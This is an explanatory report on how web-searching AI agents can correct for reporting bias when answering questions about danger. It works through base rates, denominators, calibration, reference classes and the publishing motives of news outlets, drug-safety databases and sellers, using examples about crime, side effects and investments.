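# Teaching search-using AI agents to correct for reporting bias in risk questions

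## What reporting bias is and how it reaches an AI agent's answer

Reporting bias is the difference between what happens and what people publish about it. It arises because people are much more likely to report some events than others. A knife attack on a tourist makes the local news, while a tourist's uneventful weekend usually goes unreported. Medical researchers use the same term when investigators withhold unwelcome results, and some AI researchers use it for people's tendency not to write down the obvious. On questions of danger, the bias mostly makes risks look larger than they are, since people often publish a page because harm occurred. It can also make risks look smaller, as when victims stay silent or a seller publishes only good news.

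People now put such questions to AI systems that answer from web pages. A search-using agent is a language model that writes search queries, chooses which pages to open, decides when to stop, and answers from what it read. The AI summaries above ordinary search results are a related but simpler system. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes and 59% do so often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. AI answers appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025, when Google gave AI answers to 60% of queries phrased as questions. Google's Gemini app now has more than a billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

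Few of these readers check the sources. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often. Aral and colleagues report that users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Someone who reads a paragraph distilled from five crime stories may not realize that it came from crime stories, as they would if they read the stories themselves, so the model has to do most of the correcting for how the stories were selected.

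An overly alarming answer can lead someone to cancel a safe trip or stop taking a drug they need, and a falsely reassuring one can lead them into real danger. *HelpBench* (2026), which tested how well 18 models give privacy, safety and security advice, found both kinds of error. Some responses described an account login as "incredibly alarming" without considering that a family might share the account. Another suggested that a person hiding from an abuser could visit a shop in disguise because "abusers rarely go to stores midday." The test did not concern reporting bias, but it shows why a general instruction to sound calmer would be a poor remedy, because it might improve the answer about the login and make the advice about the abuser worse.

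### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks an agent, "Is this city dangerous to visit?" The agent turns the question into search queries, perhaps one about crime against tourists and another about safe districts. For each query, a search tool returns a ranked list of pages, typically with snippets, the short passages that best match the query. The agent opens some of the pages, which adds their text to its context, the material the model can use as it writes. Then it either answers or searches again. In the research system that *CORE* (2026) describes, the model itself decides which to do, guided by its instructions. Agents built for longer reports add stages before and after the search. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides their work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation.

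Researchers can record each of these steps. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) stores every turn of the loop as a "frame" that holds the query, the ranked list of documents, and any reasoning the model wrote down. A full run is the sequence of frames plus the final answer. An investigator can use this record to examine whether a bad answer came from bad search results or whether the model misread good ones.

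*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how agents move from one query to the next. It analyses the largest set of logs, 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. Nearly half of the sessions had only one query, and the longer ones analysed averaged about four. Most sessions requested one, five or ten documents at a time. From one query to the next, agents shifted to a neighbouring aspect of the topic in 37% of cases, nearly repeated the query in 32%, narrowed it in 22% and broadened it in 9%. Almost half of the time that agents broadened a query, they narrowed it again in the next one. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in the documents that earlier searches returned.

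This pattern is unhelpful for the city question. If the first results describe robberies at the main station, the agent's next query will probably be about the station or robberies. The agent is less likely to look up how many people visit the city each year. We can't tell from the logs how much this matters, because word overlap does not prove that the earlier pages caused the later query, and Ning and colleagues had no record of whether the agents' answers were right.

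### Where the skew enters

An answer can go wrong through what people published, through what the agent chose to read, and through how it weighed what it read.

Publication does its work before any search begins. Take an invented city with 2 million visitors a year, of whom 200 suffer a violent attack. Suppose half of the attacks lead to a news story or a forum post, while one untroubled visitor in 50,000 writes a post to say that nothing happened. The web then holds 100 accounts of attacks and about 40 of peaceful trips. Some 71% of the accounts describe an attack, although only 0.01% of the visits involved one. An agent that read all 140 pages with perfect even-handedness would still go badly wrong if it took that share as a guide to the risk. (Researchers have measured real gaps of this kind by comparing news coverage with causes of death.)

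The agent's reading can skew the sample further. A query about crime against tourists will match the 100 accounts of attacks much better than the 40 peaceful ones, and all five pages the agent opens may describe attacks. The order of the results also matters. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 very short documents. In one experiment, they swapped the positions of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. With the misleading document on top, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer detectably more often, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When the models received the full text of all the evidence at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one of them. The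 comparison is loose, because supplying the full text also removes the model's choice of what to open.

The same experiment shows that weighing documents is a separate problem from choosing which ones to open. When the misleading document came first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 opened the one with the right answer in 58 trials and never adopted the wrong answer in those. In the 142 trials where it didn't open that document, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time, so its trouble lay mainly in which documents it read. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, opened the document with the right answer in 181 trials but still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them.

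A leading question can produce the same split. When Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong hypothesis at the start, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 43.5 points, and the share of its runs in which searches returned any contrary evidence fell by 55.5 points. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, lost 21.2 points of accuracy without a similar fall in that share. More searching might help Luna, but it would do little for a model that already has contrary evidence in its results and still answers wrongly. The test used puzzles with one correct answer, so the results bear on how agents search and judge in general. They apply only indirectly to how agents estimate risks, although a risk question such as "Is this city dangerous?" also suggests an answer.

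In the invented city, an agent that weighs the evidence well would recognize that five accounts of attacks are easy to find in almost any place with 2 million visitors, so finding them should change its estimate very little. Publication, reading and weighing need different remedies, which the following sections cover in that order.

### The basic measures

The agent needs a base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in a defined group over a defined period or amount of exposure. None of the 140 accounts contains one. For the invented city, the base rate is 200 attacks in 2 million visits, or 1 in 10,000 visits.

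The 2 million is the denominator, meaning the number of people, trips, doses or holdings exposed to the harm. A count without a denominator can mislead. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter, compares 1,000 cases of flu in Ashland, New Hampshire, with 100,000 in New York City. Ashland has about 2,000 inhabitants and New York has more than 8 million, so 1,000 cases would be half the town, while 100,000 would be a little over 1% of the city.

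A base rate is counted over a reference class, a group of comparable cases, and choosing that class takes judgment. Suppose the invented city also has a million residents, who suffer 5,000 attacks a year. A resident's risk is then 1 in 200 per year, fifty times the visitor's 1 in 10,000 per visit. But if a visit lasts four days, the visitor's risk is 1 in 40,000 per day, which is higher than the resident's daily risk of about 1 in 73,000. An agent that uses the first figure it finds may therefore answer a different question from the one the user asked.

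Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: if an agent gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events and 10 of them happen, those forecasts are calibrated. It is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single one. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model which always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right. Similarly, an agent that gave every city the worldwide average risk could be well calibrated overall but wouldn't help someone choose between two cities. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, which covered dozens of other tests, and found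 no calibration results.

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from the outcome. It is the squared difference between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Over many events whose true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 0.2 will average 0.16. One who says 0.5 to be on the safe side will average 0.25, and one who dismisses the danger and says 0 will average 0.20. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because stating the true probability gives the best expected score, so exaggerating or dismissing a risk worsens it. The score discriminates poorly between very small probabilities, which makes it harder to test agents on rare harms.

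### The risk and the confidence in it

An answer about danger involves both the probability of harm and the agent's confidence in its estimate of that probability, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, an agent can be 95% sure that the risk in a city is about 1 in 10,000. The 95% reflects the strength of the agent's evidence for that estimate, not the level of danger in the city.

Under *ICD 203*, the analytic standard of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts should treat the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for the judgment as separate matters, and explain the uncertainty in both. A research brief from the National Intelligence University reports that senior readers' questions still revealed confusion when an assessment put both in the same sentence. A traveller who reads "I am 95% confident that there is some risk" can also confuse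 the two.

Two agents can also reach the same estimate from evidence of very different strength. One might find a police count of 200 attacks among 2 million visitors, while the other finds only a survey in which 1 of 10,000 visitors had been attacked. Both would estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000. Allowing for chance alone, a 95% range runs from about 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 8,700 for the police figure, and from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800 for the survey figure. The second agent has good reason to give a wide range or look for a better count, but its uncertainty does not in itself make the city more dangerous.

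*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this mathematically by representing a forecast as a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values the probability might take. The curve's mean is the estimate, and its spread is the uncertainty about that estimate. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20. Training on one yes-or-no outcome per question cannot teach a model to distinguish the two curves, because both give "yes" a 60% chance. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained their system on how closely human forecasters agreed. The spread it learned predicted forecasting errors more reliably than the confidence language models stated in words.

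Reporting bias can distort an agent's estimate and also make the agent too confident in it. An agent that reads thirty accounts of attacks instead of five may well answer more firmly, but the extra accounts were also written because an attack happened, so they don't reduce the bias. Similarly, the 95% ranges above account for chance variation in the count but not for attacks that victims never reported to the police.

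## How far published reports depart from actual risk

In the invented city, someone published an account of half of the attacks and one in 50,000 peaceful visits. These figures are reporting probabilities, the chances that someone publishes an account of a given kind of event where the agent can find it. An agent that knew both figures could estimate the number of attacks from the accounts. Measuring a reporting probability in real life requires counting the events without relying on the reports, and few researchers have done so. More often they compare the mix of topics in the media with official statistics, which is easier but gives an agent less information.

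Suicide is one of the harms whose media coverage has been measured directly. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* describes a community survey in India in which interviewers gathered details of 155 suicide deaths. Newspapers had covered 39.4% of them, with a range from 29% in Tamil Nadu to 47% in Uttar Pradesh. A literature review, *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, cites an Australian study by Pirkis and colleagues in which the media reported only about 1% of suicides. Older people accounted for 20% of the reported suicides but 13% of all suicides. The two studies may not have counted coverage in the same way, but the gap is wide enough that an agent can't assume a reporting probability from one country holds in another.

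### Deaths and crime in the news

The best-known recent comparison is Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). It covers the 12 leading causes of death in the United States in 2023, plus homicide, drug overdose and terrorism, which the media cover heavily. Together these 15 causes accounted for 76% of all US deaths that year. The death counts come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, except those for terrorism, which come from the Global Terrorism Index.

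To measure coverage, the team searched Media Cloud, a database of online news, for articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Acisu (2025), in a methods document with the same title, explains that each cause had its own list of keywords. An article counted only if the relevant words appeared more than once, which removed most passing mentions, such as the cause of death in an obituary. The team then compared each cause's share of deaths with its share of articles.

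Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Accidents were covered nearly in proportion, with 7.8% of deaths and 9.7% of that paper's coverage. The three outlets differed little despite their different politics, and the shares were again similar when Acisu repeated the searches on more than 200 US news sources.

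The terrorism ratio is the least reliable of these numbers. It rests on only 16 deaths, so another 16 would have halved it. The deaths are also American, while the articles include those about terrorism in foreign conflicts, and Hamas attacked Israel in 2023. The homicide ratio has a milder form of this mismatch, because its keywords include "assault" and "domestic violence", which people often survive. But the heart disease searches were also broad, and counted articles about high blood pressure, so the shortage of coverage there is probably real and may be larger than it looks.

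Changes in coverage also track changes in danger poorly. Isch's *Death in the news* describes a 2025 study that compared monthly US deaths from 14 risks with newspaper coverage from 1999 to 2020. The searches covered 823,406 articles, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, but 36 for every death from terrorism, about 11,600 times the rate for heart disease. Across all the risks, changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease rose and fell roughly with deaths, while coverage of cancer did not. An agent that finds twice as many stories about a danger as a year ago has therefore learned very little about whether the danger has grown.

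Our World in Data attributes the gap to the news's focus on new events. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same every day, whereas each murder or plane crash is a new event with its own victims. For the same reason, a large danger can receive little coverage. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, ranked the behaviours and exposures behind deaths instead of the diseases. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of US deaths in 2017, yet it had the fewest mentions of any cause in the Media Cloud news database, about 169,000 a year. Motor vehicles had about 982,000 and accounted for less than 1% of deaths. A second news database gave somewhat different results, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

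The risk of dying from a cause in a given year is the number of deaths from it divided by the population, so none of these shares is a risk. A share of coverage describes how editors divided their articles among the listed causes. If the three outlets doubled their reporting on cancer, homicide's share would fall even if the risk of homicide stayed the same. A share of deaths leaves out everyone who survived the year. Sixteen terrorism deaths among roughly 335 million people is a risk of about 1 in 21 million for the year, while heart disease killed about 1 in 500.

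An agent also could not correct an alarming estimate of murder by dividing it by 43. That ratio describes one newspaper, would change if the list of causes changed, and is based on the number of articles instead of killings. Fifty articles may be about the same murder, and many murders are not covered at all.

US adults see news about violent crime and property crime about equally often, although property crime is nearly five times as common. Pew Research Center's *The link between local news coverage and Americans’ perceptions of crime* (2024) reports that 32% of the 5,146 US adults surveyed saw news about violent crime at least weekly, and 37% saw news about property crime that often. There were 327.6 violent crimes and 1,534.8 property crimes per 100,000 people in 2025, according to FBI figures reported in USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026).

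Pew Research Center also found that 33% of people who often got local crime news were extremely or very concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 19% of those who sometimes got it and 10% of those who rarely or never did. This doesn't show that crime news causes worry, since worried people may look for more of it. The survey also didn't compare people in equally dangerous places, and residents of a violent neighbourhood have good reason both to follow crime news and to worry.

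People often misjudge the trend as well. Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, reports that 46% of Americans told Gallup in November 2026 that crime had risen over the past year. That was the lowest share since 2001, but recorded violent crime had fallen by 9.7% in 2025, and Asher sees every sign that it kept falling in 2026. News coverage can't fully explain the error. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed to the Republicans, the share of Republicans who said crime had risen dropped from 90% to 35%, while the share of Democrats who said so rose from 29% to 45%.

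In the city question, an agent may find a ranking of cities by how safe people think they are and treat it as a measure of crime. *Washington, D.C., New York Reach New Highs in Perceived Safety* (Saad, 2026) reports that Minneapolis and Seattle had fallen to record lows in Gallup's ratings. Asher compared the ratings of all 16 cities in the poll with recorded violent crime and found little resemblance. Five of the six cities with the worst ratings were on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. Those rates could still be high compared with other cities, so the five are not necessarily safe, but their ratings are poor evidence of danger.

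People may resist skewed coverage better than these surveys suggest. The psychologist Thorsten Pachur re-evaluated earlier studies of how people judge causes of death. According to a press release from the Technical University of Munich, whether a cause was dramatic did not determine whether people overestimated it, and deaths among people they knew mattered more. Pachur accepts that the media can influence how people see risks, but rejects the idea that skewed reporting necessarily skews their judgment. A person's relatives and neighbours are a small sample, but nobody picked them because something bad had happened to them. An agent has no such sample to compare with the pages it reads.

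### Side effects of drugs

Most countries watch for side effects through spontaneous reporting, in which doctors and patients choose to report suspected reactions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected such reports for decades in a database called FAERS. In March 2026 the FDA replaced it with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time instead of every three months. By March 11, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, its dashboard showed 32.8 million reports about drugs and biological products, 48% of them from consumers and others outside the health professions. About 2.9 million reports involved a death. An agent that looks up a common drug may well find thousands of reports.

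The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that health professionals and consumers, including patients, relatives and lawyers, report adverse events voluntarily. They can report to the agency or to the manufacturer, which must normally forward the report to the FDA. One report may list five drugs and three reactions without linking any drug to any reaction. No one has to show that a drug caused a reaction, and the FDA does not verify most of what the reports contain. A person who has a heart attack after taking a heart drug can therefore appear in the database whether the drug contributed to the attack, had no effect on it or delayed it by years.

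The system also has no denominator, because people who take a drug without trouble do not write in and the database doesn't record how many there are. Suppose that 10 million people take one drug and 100,000 take another, and that the first has 1,000 reports and the second has 100. The first looks ten times as dangerous. But it has one report per 10,000 users and the second has one per 1,000, so if users of both drugs are equally likely to report a reaction, the second drug causes ten times as many reactions per user. The reports alone could not reveal this. A training guide from the FDA accordingly warns against judging the likelihood of a side effect by the number of reports. (Regulators can still extract a warning from such reports, by methods that a later section describes.)

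Most drug reactions never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked for side effects in hospitals or general practices and then checked how many appeared in the official reports. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median study found that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

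Even severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches, is life-threatening and hard to overlook. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years had reached the national reporting programme. The same review cites a single Australian centre that had reported 71.6% of its 81 severe skin reactions. Some reactions are lost earlier, when patients don't mention them to their doctors. In a trial that *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* describes, patients volunteered between 1.5% and 5.1% of problems related to side effects. The figure rose to between 29% and 49% when they received a questionnaire about specific known reactions.

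An agent should not use the 94% figure to multiply every count by 17, partly because estimates of underreporting vary so widely. The right multiplier is about 6 if 82% of reactions go unreported and 50 if 98% do. Multiplying also treats every report as a true side effect, when some of the patients would have fallen ill anyway.

Publicity, by contrast, increases reporting. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists several known patterns. In the notoriety effect, reports of a reaction increase once people have heard that the drug may cause it. In the spillover effect, reports also increase for similar drugs. In the Weber effect, reports rise just after a drug comes on the market, then decline.

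*Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes a surge in side-effect reports in New Zealand after a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients in its thyroid hormone tablet. The tablet had drawn 14 reports in about 30 years. After patients' complaints received wide media coverage, the authorities received more than 1,400 reports in 18 months, about 2,000 times the earlier monthly rate. The active ingredient had not changed. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablet, so publicity need not account for every report, but no plausible change in the tablet's safety could explain an increase of that size.

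Publicity can make a drug look much more dangerous than other drugs in a database, even when the database still undercounts its reactions. In the two-drug example, suppose that users of the first drug report 6% of their reactions, and that a television programme raises this to 60%. The count rises from 1,000 to 10,000, and the drug now has as many reports per user as the second one, though it harms no more people than before. The other 40% of its reactions still go unreported.

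### Investments

With investments, the reassuring bias is often the stronger one, because sellers also publish and have every reason to present their successes. Alarming reports are still easy to find. Collapses and frauds make news, while a fund that earns an ordinary return for ten years does not, so an agent that searches for a type of investment together with the word "scam" will find plenty of results. Bernard Madoff's fraud produced both reassuring and alarming material. For years his clients received statements showing steady gains that he had invented, and after his arrest in December 2008 the scheme became one of the most heavily covered frauds in history.

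Performance records have a less obvious defect called survivorship bias. Fund companies tend to close their worst funds or merge them into better ones. If a database lists only the funds that still exist, it also leaves out the past returns of those that closed. For example, if 80 of 100 funds gain 8% in a year and the other 20 lose 12% and close, the average return is 4%. A database of the survivors will show an average of 8% for that year and no funds that lost money.

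*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) measured how much leaving out funds that had closed raises the average return of US mutual funds. It raised the average annual return by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows because companies usually close a fund after several bad years, not one, so longer samples leave out more of the failed funds. A one-point difference compounds over 15 years, in which $10,000 grows to about $27,600 at 7% a year and about $24,000 at 6%.

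Even this may understate the problem for a question about danger, because the measured bias concerns the average return, and a user who asks whether an investment is dangerous mainly wants to know the chance of a large loss. Funds that had such losses are more likely to be missing from the record. In the invented example, the survivors' record doubles the average return and reduces the apparent chance of losing money from one in five to zero. An agent that finds both news of frauds and sellers' records could overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on which it happened to open, and averaging the two would not give it a rate of loss.

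### Why each kind of source publishes

An agent can often identify a page's publisher more easily than it can measure the page's bias, and the publisher's motive suggests the bias's direction. Readers seem to notice some of this bias. Brown reports Pew Research Center findings that people who get crime news from social media or neighbourhood apps are more likely to think these sources exaggerate local crime, while people who rely on the police or politicians tend to think those sources play it down. These findings are readers' opinions and don't measure how inaccurate the sources are.

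Sources of the same kind can be biased in different directions. A law firm looking for injured clients has a reason to make a drug sound dangerous. Reed Smith, which advises manufacturers, describes the FDA's warnings about AEMS data as a "roadmap" for defence lawyers who want to challenge misuse of the data. The warnings are accurate, but the firm's clients benefit when readers take side-effect reports less seriously. The table gives the usual tendencies, but those for forums, review sites, law firms and sellers are inferred from motive rather than measured.

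| Source | What leads to publication | Which way it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | An event is new, dramatic and easy to tell as a story | Overstates rare violence; understates common illness and slow harms |
| Forum | Someone has had a bad experience and wants help or wants to warn others | Usually overstates; can understate where members own the investment or like the product they discuss |
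| Review site | A customer feels strongly, or a seller asks satisfied customers to write | Either way; ordinary experiences are scarce |
| Regulator's database | A patient, doctor or lawyer suspects a side effect, or a manufacturer passes on a report | Misses most reactions; exaggerates differences between drugs after publicity; gives no rate |
| Law firm | The firm wants clients or wants to help the ones it has | Overstates when it seeks injured people; understates when it defends manufacturers |
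| Seller | A good result may bring in buyers | Understates, and drops failed products from the record; overstates when it sells protection against the danger |

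## Defining the risk and finding its base rate

An agent may know which way each kind of source tends to err without knowing how large the risk is. To estimate the risk, it needs a count of the harm and a count of the people exposed to it. It should look for both before reading any incident reports, because an agent that starts by reading about robberies will probably keep searching for them.

The procedure has five steps:

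1. Restate "dangerous" as a particular harm to a particular group, over a stated exposure and period.
2. Choose a reference class that resembles the user's situation.
3. Find a count of the harm in that class and the denominator that belongs to it.
4. Write down the year and area each figure covers, and what its compilers counted and left out.
5. Only then read incident reports, and treat them as possible reasons to adjust the rate.

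In the first step, "Is this city dangerous to visit?" might become "What is the chance that an adult tourist suffers a violent attack during a four-day visit, at last year's rates?" Each part of the new question affects the answer. For example, the risk may be many times higher if the harm includes pickpocketing. "Is this drug dangerous?" might become "How much does taking this drug for a year raise the chance of a serious bleed in people over 65?" The increase is measured against similar people who don't take the drug, because some of those who take it would have bled anyway. For an investment, the harm might be losing more than half of the money within five years.

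Users rarely specify all this, so the agent has to choose the rest and tell them what it chose. If a missing detail, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, would greatly change the answer, the agent should ask about it.

A source often gives the risk for a different amount of exposure than the user's. Multiplying is accurate enough for small risks, so 1 in 40,000 per day becomes 1 in 10,000 over four days, but it overstates larger ones. If 5% of the remaining companies in a group default each year, the share that defaults within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, rather than the 50% that multiplying gives. Both calculations assume a constant risk, which is doubtful for a drug that causes most of its reactions in the first month.

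### Where to find counts and denominators

Statistical offices, disease registries, trial sponsors and credit-rating agencies count whole populations, including people who had nothing happen to them. Their tables rarely contain the words "dangerous" or "safe", so a query in the user's own words tends to find news stories and forum posts instead. The agent does better when it searches with the words used in the tables' headings. The query patterns below follow those headings, and the agent fills in the words in capitals.

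| Risk | Who publishes a count and a denominator | Query patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Crime against residents | Police forces; national crime surveys | CITY recorded assaults per 100,000 population YEAR; COUNTRY crime victimization survey violence prevalence |
| Crime against visitors | Police forces, for victims; tourist boards, for visits | CITY police statistics non-resident victims YEAR; CITY visitor arrivals overnight stays YEAR |
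| Death from a given cause | Death registries and census offices | COUNTRY mortality rate CAUSE by age and sex YEAR |
| Side effect of a drug | Trial sponsors; regulators, in drug labels; researchers who follow patients | DRUG prescribing information adverse reactions placebo; DRUG REACTION incidence per 1,000 person-years cohort |
| Default on a bond | Credit-rating agencies | annual default study cumulative default rate RATING five-year |
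| Failure of a business or fund | Statistical offices; databases that keep closed funds | COUNTRY business survival rate INDUSTRY; FUND TYPE liquidation rate including closed funds |

Another advantage of trial reports is that they include a comparison group. If 3% of patients on a drug and 2% of those on a placebo have severe headaches, the drug accounts for about one extra case per 100 patients. Counting only the cases among patients on the drug would suggest three. US drug labels list reactions from trials, usually with percentages, separately from reactions that doctors and patients reported after the drug went on sale. The labels usually give no rate for these later reports.

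Trials are often too small to measure rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. This estimate uses a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An agent that reads "no cases in trials" should therefore report an upper limit rather than a risk of zero.

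Default tables can avoid the survivorship bias that distorts fund records, because a rating agency can follow every company that held a certain rating at the start of a year, including those that later fail. An agent looking at funds should check whether the compilers followed every fund from the start of the period, including those that later closed.

Finding such figures is hard for agents. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tests the separate skills involved, using 89 web research tasks with answers that skilled people had worked out. In "Find Number" tasks, the agent must find a reliable figure, such as the total number of US recalls of medical devices in a certain category. Some numbers it finds will be wrong, and others will look credible but be out of date or defined slightly differently. In "Derive Number" tasks, it must combine several figures, any of which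 it could get wrong. A base rate usually requires two figures. If an agent finds each correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get both right only 64% of the time.

"Populate Reference Class" tasks require a list of every case that fits a description. Bosse and colleagues point out that an agent compiling a list of pathogen leaks from laboratories can't easily tell when the list is complete. Sometimes the agent can instead check every candidate on a complete list, as when it looks for US government departments that have suffered a cybersecurity breach. For a risk question, checking a complete list is much better when possible, because that list is also the denominator of the base rate.

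### Checking the figures

Suppose a headline reports that attacks on visitors to a city rose from 150 to 200 in a year. If the number of visits doubled from 1 million to 2 million, the risk per visit fell by a third, from about 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 10,000. An agent that can't find the number of visits should say that it has a count but no rate, and perhaps give a range for the risk based on the smallest and largest plausible numbers of visits.

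A stale figure causes the largest errors when the agent combines it with a recent one. Suppose there were 200 attacks in 2 million visits this year, but the agent divides the 200 by 500,000 visits from a year when a pandemic kept most tourists at home. It gets 1 in 2,500, four times the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The date on the page may not help, since an article from this month can repeat a ten-year-old statistic. The agent needs to find the year in which each count was made.

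Rates for large areas average over differences within them. The city's million residents suffer 5,000 attacks a year, or 1 for every 200 residents. Suppose half of these attacks take place in one district with 100,000 residents. That is 1 attack for every 40 residents there and 1 for every 360 elsewhere, so the citywide rate is too low for the district and too high for the rest of the city. A national rate could be even further off.

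However, the local figure of 1 in 40 overstates the risk to residents if the district contains the main station, because many of the victims were only passing through. To correct for this, the agent would need to know how many people spend time in the district, and for how long. Police forces seldom publish that, so the agent may only be able to say that the district is worse than the rest of the city by an uncertain amount.

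Official counts can also omit cases. Deaths are hard to overlook, but many victims of assault never go to the police. A crime survey, which asks a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime, can estimate how many don't report it. If police in another city record 200 attacks and a survey suggests that victims report 40% of them, the better estimate is 500. The survey should cover the same kind of crime in a similar place. Without such a survey, the agent should present the police figure as a minimum.

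### Choosing a reference class

A broad class, such as all visitors to a city, usually has plenty of data but may not resemble the user, while a narrow one may fit the user well but contain almost no cases. Suppose 500 of the invented city's yearly visitors are women over 60 travelling alone in March. At the general rate of 1 in 10,000, one of them would be attacked about once in 20 years. By the rule of three, a year without attacks would show only that their risk is probably below 1 in 170, which is much less informative than the general rate.

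An agent should narrow the reference class only by features that are likely to change the risk substantially and for which someone has published figures. Age matters greatly for heart disease, and dose for most side effects. The agent should also choose its classes before comparing their rates. Otherwise it can keep trying classes until one supports the alarming story it has just read or the reassuring answer the user hopes for.

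Two reasonable classes can still give very different answers. Suppose the user is 25 and plans to spend the evenings in bars. The rate for all visitors is 1 in 10,000. The tourist board has also surveyed 4,000 young visitors who went out at night, and 4 of them had suffered an attack, or 1 in 1,000. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the tenfold gap, since the 95% range for the survey figure runs from about 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 390.

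The agent can first check the group's figure against the total for all visitors. Suppose young people who go out at night account for 300,000 of the 2 million visits. At the survey's rate of 1 in 1,000, they would suffer 300 attacks, but all visitors together suffered only 200. If that total is complete, the group's risk can't exceed 200 in 300,000, or 1 in 1,500. So the survey probably either included unusually many victims by chance or counted threats and scuffles that the total leaves out.

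The agent can then combine the two classes by treating the broad rate as imaginary visits and adding them to the survey. For example, it might give the broad rate the weight of 10,000 visits, which would include one attack. The combined estimate is (4 + 1) / (4,000 + 10,000), or 1 in 2,800. This passes the earlier check because it implies about 107 attacks on young people who go out at night, which leaves 93 for the other 1.7 million visits, or about 1 in 18,000.

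The weight of 10,000 is a judgment about how much groups of visitors differ. An agent that expected them to differ little might use 100,000, and would get 14 attacks in 104,000 visits, or about 1 in 7,400. The survey is small, so this choice matters a good deal, and the agent should give a range of roughly 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 8,000, alongside the figure for visitors in general. It should also tell the user that the difference comes from going out at night, which they can change.

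Averaging is more useful when the agent doesn't know which class the user belongs to. The agent should weight each rate by the probability that the user is in that class. If there is a one-in-four chance that this visitor is young and will go out at night, the estimate is ¼ × 1/2,800 + ¾ × 1/18,000, or about 1 in 7,600.

When a city publishes nothing and the agent has to rely on similar cities, the geometric mean is a suitable average. Suppose three similar cities have rates of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Their ordinary mean is about 1 in 2,600, and the third city accounts for most of it. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three rates multiplied together, is about 1 in 5,800. It treats a rate ten times too high and a rate ten times too low as equally large errors, which is sensible if the agent has no reason to think one city is a better match than the others.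 When the rates are this far apart, the agent should report the range as well as the average. It should also check that the figures are independent, because three websites that copied the same police table provide only one estimate.

### What models estimate without searching

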